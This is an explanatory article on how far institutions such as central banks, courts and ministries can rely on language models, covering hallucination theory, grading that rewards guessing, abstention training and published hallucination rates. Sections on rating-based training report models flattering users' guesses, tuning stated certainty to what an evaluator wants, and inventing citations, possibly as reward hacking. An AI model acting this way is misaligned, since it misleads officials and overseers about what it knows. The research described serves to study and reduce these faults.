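# Relying on AI models for economic and institutional judgement: confident errors, objectivity and the evidence needed to defer

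## What an institution relies on when it relies on a model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Central banks, courts and government departments now use them to summarise documents, search archives, write code and help prepare forecasts. Much of this work is clerical, but some of it is close to judgement, such as choosing which risks a committee reads about, assessing how strong a case looks or estimating how likely a downturn is. An institution that relies on a model for these tasks needs to know what sort of output it is getting, because a check that works well on one sort can be useless on another.

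### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and answer questions. When a user types a question, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it.

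The model doesn't look anything up in that loop. The UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, says that a public chatbot's output is the most likely combination of words and "not necessarily the most accurate answer". The most likely answer is often accurate, because most of what people write about well-documented matters is roughly right. Where there is little training text on a subject, the model still produces fluent sentences, but they may be wrong.

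A model's training text also contains nothing from after a certain date, called the training cutoff. So a model working from training alone cannot supply last month's unemployment figure. Someone has to give it the figure or a way to look it up.

The simplest way to give a model a document is to paste it into the question. For collections too large to paste, developers use retrieval-augmented generation. *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, a March 2026 overview by Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, describes the steps: a user asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages in a chosen collection, the system adds them to the question, and the model answers from the enlarged text. In September 2025, Governor Bullock explained in *Technology and the Future of Central Banking at the RBA* that staff at the Reserve Bank of Australia had begun testing a chatbot that draws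 on nearly 20,000 of the bank's analytical documents.

Araujo and colleagues write that the information in such answers comes "exclusively" from the chosen collection. That seems too strong, because the model still composes the answer token by token and can misread a passage or fill a gap from its training. The more dependable benefit is that the answer can cite a passage, which an official can then open and check.

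Other systems let the model send requests to a search engine or a database. The same overview gives an example from work at the Bank of Thailand and the European Central Bank (ECB). A user asks for the inflation rate in Germany and Thailand last year. One program rewrites "last year" as 2024, another splits the question by country, a third builds the database requests, and others can judge the result and write the reply. The figure comes from official data, but if the first program puts in the wrong year, the reply will give the official figure for that year instead of the one the user asked about.

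*MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026) applies a similar idea to central banks' econometrics. A coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs, reads workflow files, a verified dictionary of standard model specifications and a tested reference library, so it starts from checked specifications instead of whatever its training makes likely.

### One question, three kinds of output

A hypothetical finance ministry asks a model each quarter for the probability that unemployment in one region will exceed 6% within a year. If it does, the region will lose 100 million. A support payment of 20 million would prevent that loss. The payment would not change the unemployment rate, so the ministry can see afterwards whether unemployment exceeded 6%, whether or not it pays.

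If the probability is *p*, withholding the payment costs 100*p* million on average, while paying always costs 20 million. A ministry that cares only about the average cost should therefore pay when *p* is above 20%.

Suppose that this quarter the model returns three sentences. The first is a statement of fact, that unemployment in the region was 5.4% last quarter. The second is an assessment, that the local labour market is fragile because one exporter employs a tenth of the workforce. The third is a forecast, that unemployment has a 30% probability of exceeding 6% within a year. All three have the same even tone, and a busy reader will probably read them as one piece of advice.

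The 5.4% should have a published record behind it, so an official can check it against the statistical release. The typical failure with such a figure is hallucination, in which the model presents a statement as fact although the statement is false or the model's sources do not support it. If the model cites a bulletin that contains no regional figures, the 5.4% is a hallucination even if it later proves correct, because nobody could have learned it from that bulletin. The UK Judiciary uses the word more widely, for any "incorrect or misleading results", which includes weak arguments and poor forecasts that an official cannot catch by opening the source. The model could also have abstained, which means declining to answer or stating that it does not know. The ministry would then have needed a few minutes to find the figure in the official tables.

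An assessment such as "fragile" can't be checked against a table, because it weighs considerations against one another. It can be poor even if every fact in it is true. It may leave out something important, rely on something irrelevant, or change when the user rewords the question. For example, it may correctly include the fact that an exporter employs a tenth of the workforce but omit that the exporter has a full order book for three years. An assessment is objective to the extent that it depends on the features of the case that bear on the question, and not on who asks, how they phrase it or which answer they hope for. An institution can test this by changing an irrelevant detail to see whether the verdict changes, or by comparing the considerations in the answer with a list that competent people drew up beforehand.

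Sometimes a partial outside check also exists. In *Narratives under the microscope*, Gorduza, Silva Paranhos and Yotzov (2026) used language models to turn transcripts of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee from 2015 to 2017 into measures of each member's views on inflation and growth. Nobody can look up how worried a member really was about inflation, but the votes are on record. Both the inflation and growth measures predicted votes to raise rates, while only the growth measures explained votes to cut them. This is some reassurance that the measures pick up something real, though a measure could track the votes quite well and still be wrong about particular speeches.

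The 30% forecast can't be checked on the day the model produces it. Even a year later, the outcome provides little evidence, because a 30% forecast is consistent with unemployment either staying below 6% or going above it. Only a series of forecasts, each dated before its outcome, can show whether the model's probabilities are reliable. One property to look for is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and results. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen.

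*Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) describes an ECB machine-learning model, not a language model, that shows the uncertainty in its forecasts. It uses some 60 economic indicators to forecast a range for core inflation, which excludes energy and food. The range runs from the 16th to the 84th percentile of the model's forecast, so inflation should fall inside it about 68% of the time if the model is calibrated. For the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the range lay mostly or entirely above the official projections, and inflation came in 20 basis points (0.2 percentage points) higher than projected. The range was a useful warning signal, but four quarters are too few to tell whether it contains 68% of outcomes rather than 50% or 90%.

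Calibration is not enough either. If the region's unemployment passes 6% in one year out of five, a model that answered 20% every quarter would be calibrated over the long run. But 20% is the ministry's break-even point, so the forecast would not help it decide in which years to pay.

### Wrong, and wrong with confidence

Every source is wrong some of the time, so institutions focus their checking where they see doubt. A junior analyst who writes "about 5.4%, from memory" shows the reader what to check. The same wrong figure stated without qualification gives no such cue, and a model's prose can be just as fluent when nothing supports it. The UK Judiciary's list of signs that a chatbot may have produced a court submission includes writing that looks persuasive but on closer inspection contains "obvious substantive errors". Some such submissions cite cases that do not exist.

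Institutions make a model's confident errors worse because they pass text along. An official copies a figure into a briefing, somebody else builds a speech on the briefing, and by then nobody in the room can say where the figure came from or how certain it was. A ministry can put a confident wrong answer into a budget, whereas the same answer given to a private user misleads one person.

A probability forecast also expresses how confident the model is. Suppose the region's real chance of passing 6% is 30%, and compare a forecast of 18% with a forecast of 2%. Both fall below the 20% threshold, so either would lead the ministry to withhold the payment and lose 30 million on average, when paying would have cost 20 million. But officials who see 18% are more likely to telephone the regional office or run a second model before they decide, because they can see that a small error would reverse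 the choice, whereas a forecast of 2% makes the decision look settled.

The ministry needs the model to express more doubt where it is more likely to be wrong. If the model hedged everything it said, the hedges would not show the ministry which sentences to question.

### What institutions use models for now, and what they keep back

Central banks have published the most detail on how they use AI. Araujo and colleagues sort their uses of generative AI into economic and monetary analysis, forecasting, statistics, and the supervision of banks and payment systems. Denmark's central bank reads job advertisements with language models to track demand for skills, and the Bank of Italy has helped build a system that finds the relevant passages in European rules on banks' liquidity. *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (Cingari, 2026) reports that Germany's Bundesbank has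 text assistants, document analysis and a model that evaluates euro area central banks' communications. Most of the 31 central banks in a 2026 benchmarking exercise still use traditional models for macroeconomic analysis, and most economics departments now add machine learning or AI, according to Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI*. Economists outside the central banks have used language models to simulate the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, though one of the simulation's makers, in George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes* (2026), calls it a simulator and not a forecaster.

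Araujo and colleagues note that the National Statistics Office, part of India's statistics ministry, has opened a connection that lets AI assistants query official data directly.

Central banks leave the decision to people. "We are not using AI to formulate or set monetary policy", Bullock told a Perth audience in 2025. In a February 2026 speech, *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve*, the Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller said the aim was to reduce friction in routine work so that staff have more time for judgement.

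Courts set more detailed limits, which differ between jurisdictions. The UK Judiciary accepts AI for summaries, presentations and administrative work, advises against it for legal analysis and for legal research that a judge cannot verify, and holds judges personally responsible for whatever is issued in their name. Part of its reasoning is that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis". That claim is about the chatbots of October 2025 and will become outdated, but judges' personal responsibility does not depend on it. Quebec's courts allow AI for supporting tasks and reserve reasoning, deliberation and the assessment of evidence for judges, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). The High Court of Gujarat, in India, goes further and also rules out AI for drafting judgments and for considering bail or sentence, according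 to Free Press Journal's *Using AI In The Courts* (April 2026). Los Angeles County, by contrast, has a pilot that helps judges craft rulings in some cases, according to a March 2026 newspaper report cited in Daily Journal's *Beyond chatbots*.

Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, argues that people can keep all the formal authority while AI shapes the evidence they see. A committee can weigh only the risks that appear in its papers. Mustacchi wants institutions to keep enough records to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limits they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode the result, and who took responsibility for using it. This is an argument about how organisations work, not a measured effect, but it rightly focuses on deference, which means adopting a model's judgement in place of one's own rather than treating it as one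 piece of evidence.

Officials at the finance ministry might compare the AI model's 30% with a statistical model's 12% and a letter from the regional office, and argue about the gap. Or they might follow a rule that releases the money whenever the AI model's figure passes 20%. A minister signs the payment in both cases, but only in the second has the ministry deferred to the model. It could also end up deferring without adopting a rule, if it stopped commissioning the other estimates.

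## How a language model comes to state falsehoods with confidence

A model can repeat errors, myths and old figures from its training text, but it can also produce falsehoods that nobody ever wrote. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this would happen even if every sentence in the training text were true. They argue that training on text builds in a certain rate of error, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing over abstaining. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

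### Errors that arise even from true text

The argument links writing valid statements to classifying statements as valid or not. Any language model can be used as a classifier, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If that classifier does badly, the model must also produce errors when it writes.

To make the link exact, take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into valid statements, V, and errors, E. Write |V| and |E| for the number of each. Now build a test. Half of it consists of valid statements, in the proportions in which people write them, and half consists of errors picked at random. The classifier labels a statement valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

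err ≥ 2 × iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures a weak form of miscalibration. For the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives them and their share of the kind of writing that the training text samples.

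The 2 comes from the design of the test. Errors make up half of the test, so each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. If the classifier wrongly accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. Each valid statement that the classifier wrongly rejects has a probability of at most 1/|E| in the model, so together these statements account for at most |V|/|E| of what the model writes. But a calibrated model gives its low-probability statements about the same total probability as they have in people's writing, and whatever part of that total doesn't go to valid statements goes to errors.

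Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in the training text and the model always answers with a date. One date is right and 364 are wrong. The model has no information favouring any date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the classifier's threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, which makes up half of the test. Its error rate, iiv, is therefore 1/2. No date clears the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound comes to 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

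### Facts that appear only once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing lets us estimate how much birthday information a training text lacks, even though nobody can list all the missing birthdays. In a large sample, the fraction of observations that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new.

Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, meaning facts like birthdays that follow no pattern. Their singleton rate, sr, is the fraction of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. If there are N training examples, and every question has at least |E| possible wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%

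err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model, trained on text with no further training, should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound depends on the amount of text. With 100 million training examples, the two middle terms lower it by about 2 percentage points, to 18%. With one million, they lower it by about 12 points, to 8%. The birthdays the model gets wrong need not be the ones that appeared once. The number that appeared once only indicates how many others never appeared.

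Much of what a ministry might ask about is similar. Thousands of articles repeat a country's inflation rate, while one region's unemployment rate for one quarter may appear in a single bulletin. A model's good record on national figures is therefore weak evidence about its regional ones. (Unemployment rates are not quite arbitrary, since one quarter's rate is a fair guide to the next, but that helps a model to be close and not to be exact.)

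Models also make errors about facts that are not rare. They are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though real references usually appear many times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Models can also err because they are badly suited to a task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because models process text in tokens rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before it answers, correctly counted one.

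### Why the theorem does not make hallucination inevitable

The theorem assumes error-free training text and treats every statement as either valid or invalid. Errors in the text would only raise the model's error rate. The assumption that δ is small matters more. It is reasonable for base models, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling a whole group of probabilities up or down, and training optimizes for such improvements. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this, since the base model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were correct.

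A model that abstains can have an error rate of zero without violating the bound, because its δ can be large. Suppose a model always replies "I don't know" when asked for the missing birthday. If people who write about this birthday always give a date, the model has put all its probability on a reply that never appears in their writing, so δ is 1. The right-hand side of the bound is then below zero, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate.

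Kalai and colleagues give the more useful example of a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, went further in a talk of the same name, saying he saw no reason in principle why later training could not reduce hallucinations to zero.

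Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, reach the opposite conclusion. Their proof lists all possible models and all possible questions, and pairs the first model with the first question, the second with the second, and so on. It defines the true answer to each question as something other than the paired model's answer, so every model is wrong on at least one question. But the proof defines hallucination as any mismatch with that true answer, which would include an abstention. Mohsin and colleagues also use the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop running, which no algorithm can answer in every case. In that argument they write that a refusal to answer "reveals incompleteness", which is a different fault from hallucinating.

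So the disagreement is largely about the word. No model can answer every question correctly, but these proofs don't rule out a model that leaves some questions unanswered.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability *c* of being right, a guess scores *c* points on average and an abstention scores none, so guessing gives a higher average score however small *c* is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth could score "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

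*Nature* published a revised version of the work in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It compares two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and hardly ever abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors.

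The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence that the examiner wants the model to have before it answers. A model with confidence *c* can then expect this many points from answering:

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − *t* gives *c* − *t*, so answering has a positive expected score exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. The 2025 paper mistakenly prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain, while a model that is 80% confident has an expected score of 0.2 points and should answer.

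The ministry can choose *t* by comparing the harm from a wrong answer with the benefit of a right one. If a wrong regional figure does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. Even a penalty of one point per wrong answer reverses the ranking of the two OpenAI models. Per hundred questions, o4-mini scores −56.2 and GPT-5-mini −4.8, though both would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

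Stating the penalty also changes which improvements look worthwhile to a developer. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. On ordinary questions, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy for all four models, in Grok 4's case from 49% to 36%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised all four scores. However, stating the penalty did not by itself make the models cautious enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

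Users can state payoffs too, without retraining the model. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4, which makes answering worthwhile above 70% confidence. They also asked for a confidence figure and added a few principles about truthfulness. On PopQA, a benchmark that emphasises little-known facts, GPT-5 mini went from answering 97% of the questions to answering 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53.3% to 35.5%. Still, a model that judged its confidence accurately and followed the payoffs would have kept that share below 30%. Inviting models to write "I don't know" when uncertain, without stating payoffs, had more erratic effects. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, and a small Llama model answered 0.2%.

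### What training on ratings does to confidence

After training a model on text, developers usually train it on ratings. People compare pairs of answers, or an automated grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This removes many errors, including common misconceptions that the model picked up from the text. But it no longer pushes the model to stay calibrated, as the training on text did.

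Suppose that among questions that look alike to the model, the answer is A in 60% of cases and B in 40%. Training on text favors a model that gives A a probability of 60%, while training that rewards right answers favors one that always picks A. Always picking A makes the model right more often, but the probability it gives to A is then close to 100% and no longer shows how often A is right. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy less closely after this kind of training than before.

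According to *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), training on ratings shifts the balance between overconfidence and underconfidence, and the shift depends on the data and the objective. A model trained by raters who reward caution can give a different mix of hedged and confidently wrong answers from one trained by raters who reward confident brevity, even when the questions are equally hard.

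Training on ratings can also make a model more likely to agree with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If raters prefer answers that match their beliefs, training makes agreement more likely whether or not the belief is true. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* describes models adjusting their expressed certainty to what an evaluator seems to want. An official who types "unemployment in the region is still below 5%, isn't it?" therefore makes a yes more likely. If the model agrees without hedging, its repetition of the official's guess looks like independent confirmation. The official can sometimes detect this by asking again with the opposite hint.

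Raters who don't open the sources may similarly reward answers that merely look well sourced. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether this leads models to invent citations, using 900 questions about US case law, scientific literature and medicine and twelve versions of open models. Some versions were base models and the others were at various stages of later training. Later training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also raised the rate, and this effect was 47.8 percentage points larger in the later-trained versions than in the base models. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect, so length alone does not explain the result.

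Naboulsi also built a scoring program that looked only at the surface features of citations and never checked whether the cited works existed. It scored the later-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, because they contained more citations. Still, Naboulsi concludes that rewards are "possibly, but not proven" to be the cause of the inventions. Later training also teaches models to follow instructions, including requests for sources, which could explain the inventions instead. Naboulsi had predicted that inventions would increase most where the incentive to invent was strongest, and they did not. The models tested were also smaller than the leading ones. The warning to officials applies whatever the cause, because asking a model that has no search tool to add its sources can produce more false ones.

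### The answer-or-abstain choice inside a model

A model that confidently answers an impossible question can still contain internal signs that the question is impossible. The model processes text through a stack of layers. Components in each layer add to a running total, and the final total determines the probability of each possible next token.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured whether that total favoured answering or abstaining just before the first token of a reply. They subtracted the score of the most likely token that would begin an abstention from the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The sign of the difference matched the model's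 eventual choice to answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the models leaned more strongly towards answering the answerable one about 81% of the time. But they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

The researchers attached an adjustable dial to each component to find the ones responsible. They trained the dials to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, while also pushing every dial towards "on" in one run and towards "off" in another. The components that mattered, a median of 5.2%, were those whose dials resisted the push. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining tend to act late and are often too weak to reverse the tendency to answer that has already built up. When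 the researchers amplified the answering components tenfold, unnecessary abstentions almost vanished. When they amplified the abstaining components a thousandfold, many unanswerable questions still received answers.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small program to read these components directly. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own lean did, and the rate of unnecessary abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. So the models contained useful information that their replies did not reflect. But the study covered only unanswerable questions, for example ones where the benchmark's creators had removed a necessary document. It did not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as what the regional unemployment rate was last quarter.

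### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also change the rewards. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The training method generates several replies to the same question and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. If abstentions and wrong answers both score −1, the model learns nothing from a group that contains only those two. With the three-way reward, an abstention in such a group scores above average and becomes more likely. If the group also contains a right answer, that answer scores highest, so the model doesn't learn to abstain on everything.

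The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as averages over four question-answering benchmarks. The remaining replies were abstentions.

| Method | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

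The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstentions. Without documents, it produced a few more right answers and many more wrong ones. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half, both with and without documents. With documents, the share of the model's answers that were right rose from 41% under prompting to 70%.

That may still not be good enough for the ministry. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, the three-way model with documents scores 44.4 − 18.8 = 25.6 points per hundred questions. With a penalty of 3, which suits someone who wants 75% confidence, it scores −12, which is worse than giving no answers at all. The training used a penalty of 1, and a higher one might have produced a more cautious model.

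The right reward for abstaining is hard to find, and it differs between models. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams and varied the reward for abstaining. At a reward of 0.3, wrong answers from Qwen-3-4B fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. At the same reward, Granite-3.3-2B abstained on every question. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but Granite's complete abstention is unlikely to be noise. On open-ended maths problems, the reward alone did not teach Granite to abstain. The model had almost never produced "I don't know" during training, so the reward had almost nothing to reinforce.

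*KARL* (2026) explains why a model can end up always abstaining. Early in training, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which pushes the model towards abstaining. Once all the replies in a group are abstentions, none scores above average and learning stops. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjust the abstention reward during training instead of keeping it fixed, using the consistency of the model's replies to a question as a sign of its confidence. Their method beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets without losing accuracy. Because that is barely more than half, the method looks like a modest improvement rather than a solution.

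### What search and supplied documents change

Search helps most with the rare facts that models struggle to learn in training. If a system finds the regional bulletin, it no longer matters how often the unemployment rate appeared in the training text. But the search can fail, and Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading then still rewards a guess.

Documents can also lead a model to answer more often, even when its answer is wrong. When Wei and colleagues tested Llama with prompting only, documents raised the share of right answers by 5.6 percentage points on average, but also raised the share of wrong answers by a point because the model abstained less. On MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several facts, right answers rose from 10.5% to 12.5% and wrong ones from 64.7% to 73.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, documents cut the average share of wrong answers from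 61.4% to 46.5%.

Mohsin and colleagues list several ways retrieval can go wrong. The search program may rank a poor passage above a good one, the model can take in only a limited amount of text, and the generated sentence may be only loosely based on the retrieved passage, which allows the model to cite a real source for a claim that the source does not contain. Suppose the ministry's system finds a bulletin that gives 5.4% as the national unemployment rate, and the model writes that regional unemployment was 5.4%, with a link to the bulletin. An official who clicks the link and searches for "5.4" will find the number, but will notice the mistake only by reading the heading of the table.

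Systems that search a database before answering still produce false answers. Naboulsi cites earlier research that found rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools of this kind. One remedy is to revise a draft answer against the retrieved passages. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports how much this editing improves the draft's support in the evidence and how often the edited version keeps the draft's original intent. Both measures are needed because editing can make a sentence better supported by changing what it claims.

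### Objections to the incentive account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better grading cannot fix hallucination, because the architecture causes it. On this view, a model represents patterns among words and has no access to what the words refer to. It therefore has "no mechanism for detecting absence of grounding" and cannot determine when to abstain. A benchmark that rewards "I don't know" would only teach the model to produce that phrase in contexts similar to those where it earned points.

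The strong version of this claim does not fit the evidence from inside models. Nguyen and colleagues found signals that separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in all thirty combinations of model and benchmark. These signals may well be learned patterns and not access to truth, but a learned pattern can still lead a model to abstain mostly on questions it would get wrong, which is what an institution needs. A weaker version of the objection remains valid. Because the signals are imperfect, no grading scheme will make a model abstain on exactly the questions it would get wrong.

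Another doubt is whether rewards cause the guessing or merely accompany it. Naboulsi notes that proving this for invented citations would require changing the reward during training. Wei and colleagues did so for wrong answers in general. With the same model and training method, and without documents, the rate of wrong answers was 63.3% under one reward and 20.5% under the other. This is strong evidence that rewards matter, but it does not show that public leaderboards are why companies choose the rewards they use. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that developers effectively optimise for benchmark scores throughout their work, but they did not measure this.

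In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025), the academic Wei Xing objects on commercial grounds, arguing that users want confident answers to any question and that checking confidence takes more computation than guessing. Both objections are reasonable for a consumer chatbot but weaker for a ministry, which can afford to generate an answer twice and loses little when staff have to check the official tables. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779 on their whole experiment with four models and 4,326 questions. But if most customers do prefer confident answers, developers will have reason to keep supplying them. A ministry that buys the same model will then have to state its own penalty for errors and test whether the model responds to it.

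## Measuring invention and checking a document for it

A ministry comparing models before buying one will usually find a published hallucination rate for each. A 50% rate on AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, does not mean that half of what the model writes is false, as a reader would naturally assume.

### What a hallucination rate counts

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built the first version of the test from 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, in fields such as business, law, health and software. The model gets no documents and no search tool. Its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, to one decimal place,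 24.8 counts as correct, 25 as partially correct and 28.0 as incorrect. The rate is

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to get right, not how much of its output is false.

Suppose two hypothetical models are each asked 100 questions, and every answer is either right or wrong. Model A has an accuracy of 80% and a hallucination rate of 50%. Of the 20 questions it doesn't get right, it answers 10 wrongly and abstains on 10, so 10 of its 90 answers are wrong, or 11%. Model B has an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 4%. Of the 50 questions it doesn't get right, it answers two wrongly and abstains on 48, so two of its 52 answers are wrong, or 4%. Model A's hallucination rate is more than twelve times model B's,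 but an official who reads an answer from model A is only about three times as likely to be reading a false one.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Model A gives 30 more right answers than model B and eight more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right one does good, A is the better choice when 8*k* is less than 30, or *k* is below 3.75. A ministry that thinks a false figure in a budget does nine times as much harm as a right one does good should choose B, though its staff will have to look up nearly half the answers themselves.

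A model that knows little can also have a very low rate. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

### How the results have moved

In November 2025 GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 39%. Jackson and colleagues also report a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

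By about September 2026, the best net score on the original test was 44 and the best accuracy was 67%. Models had improved more at answering correctly than at declining to answer when they didn't know. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but also had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%), so their net scores were level.

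Artificial Analysis then changed the test. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy and the 600 that the firm had made public. Most models score lower on this version, so its results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1 on the Intelligence Index v5* (2026) gave rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67.

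The table uses some of these results to calculate the share of given answers that are wrong, which is the figure a reader of those answers needs. This share leaves out partially correct answers. For Claude Fable 5.2, the figures for wrong answers and the error rate come from the difference between accuracy and net score.

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 answers given |
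|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 81% | 49 | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1 | 67% | 73% | 24 | 26 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 58% | 11% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 48% | 4% | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 12 | 13 |

Both invented models resemble real ones, with model A close to Claude Fable 5.2 and model B close to Gemini 4 Argon.

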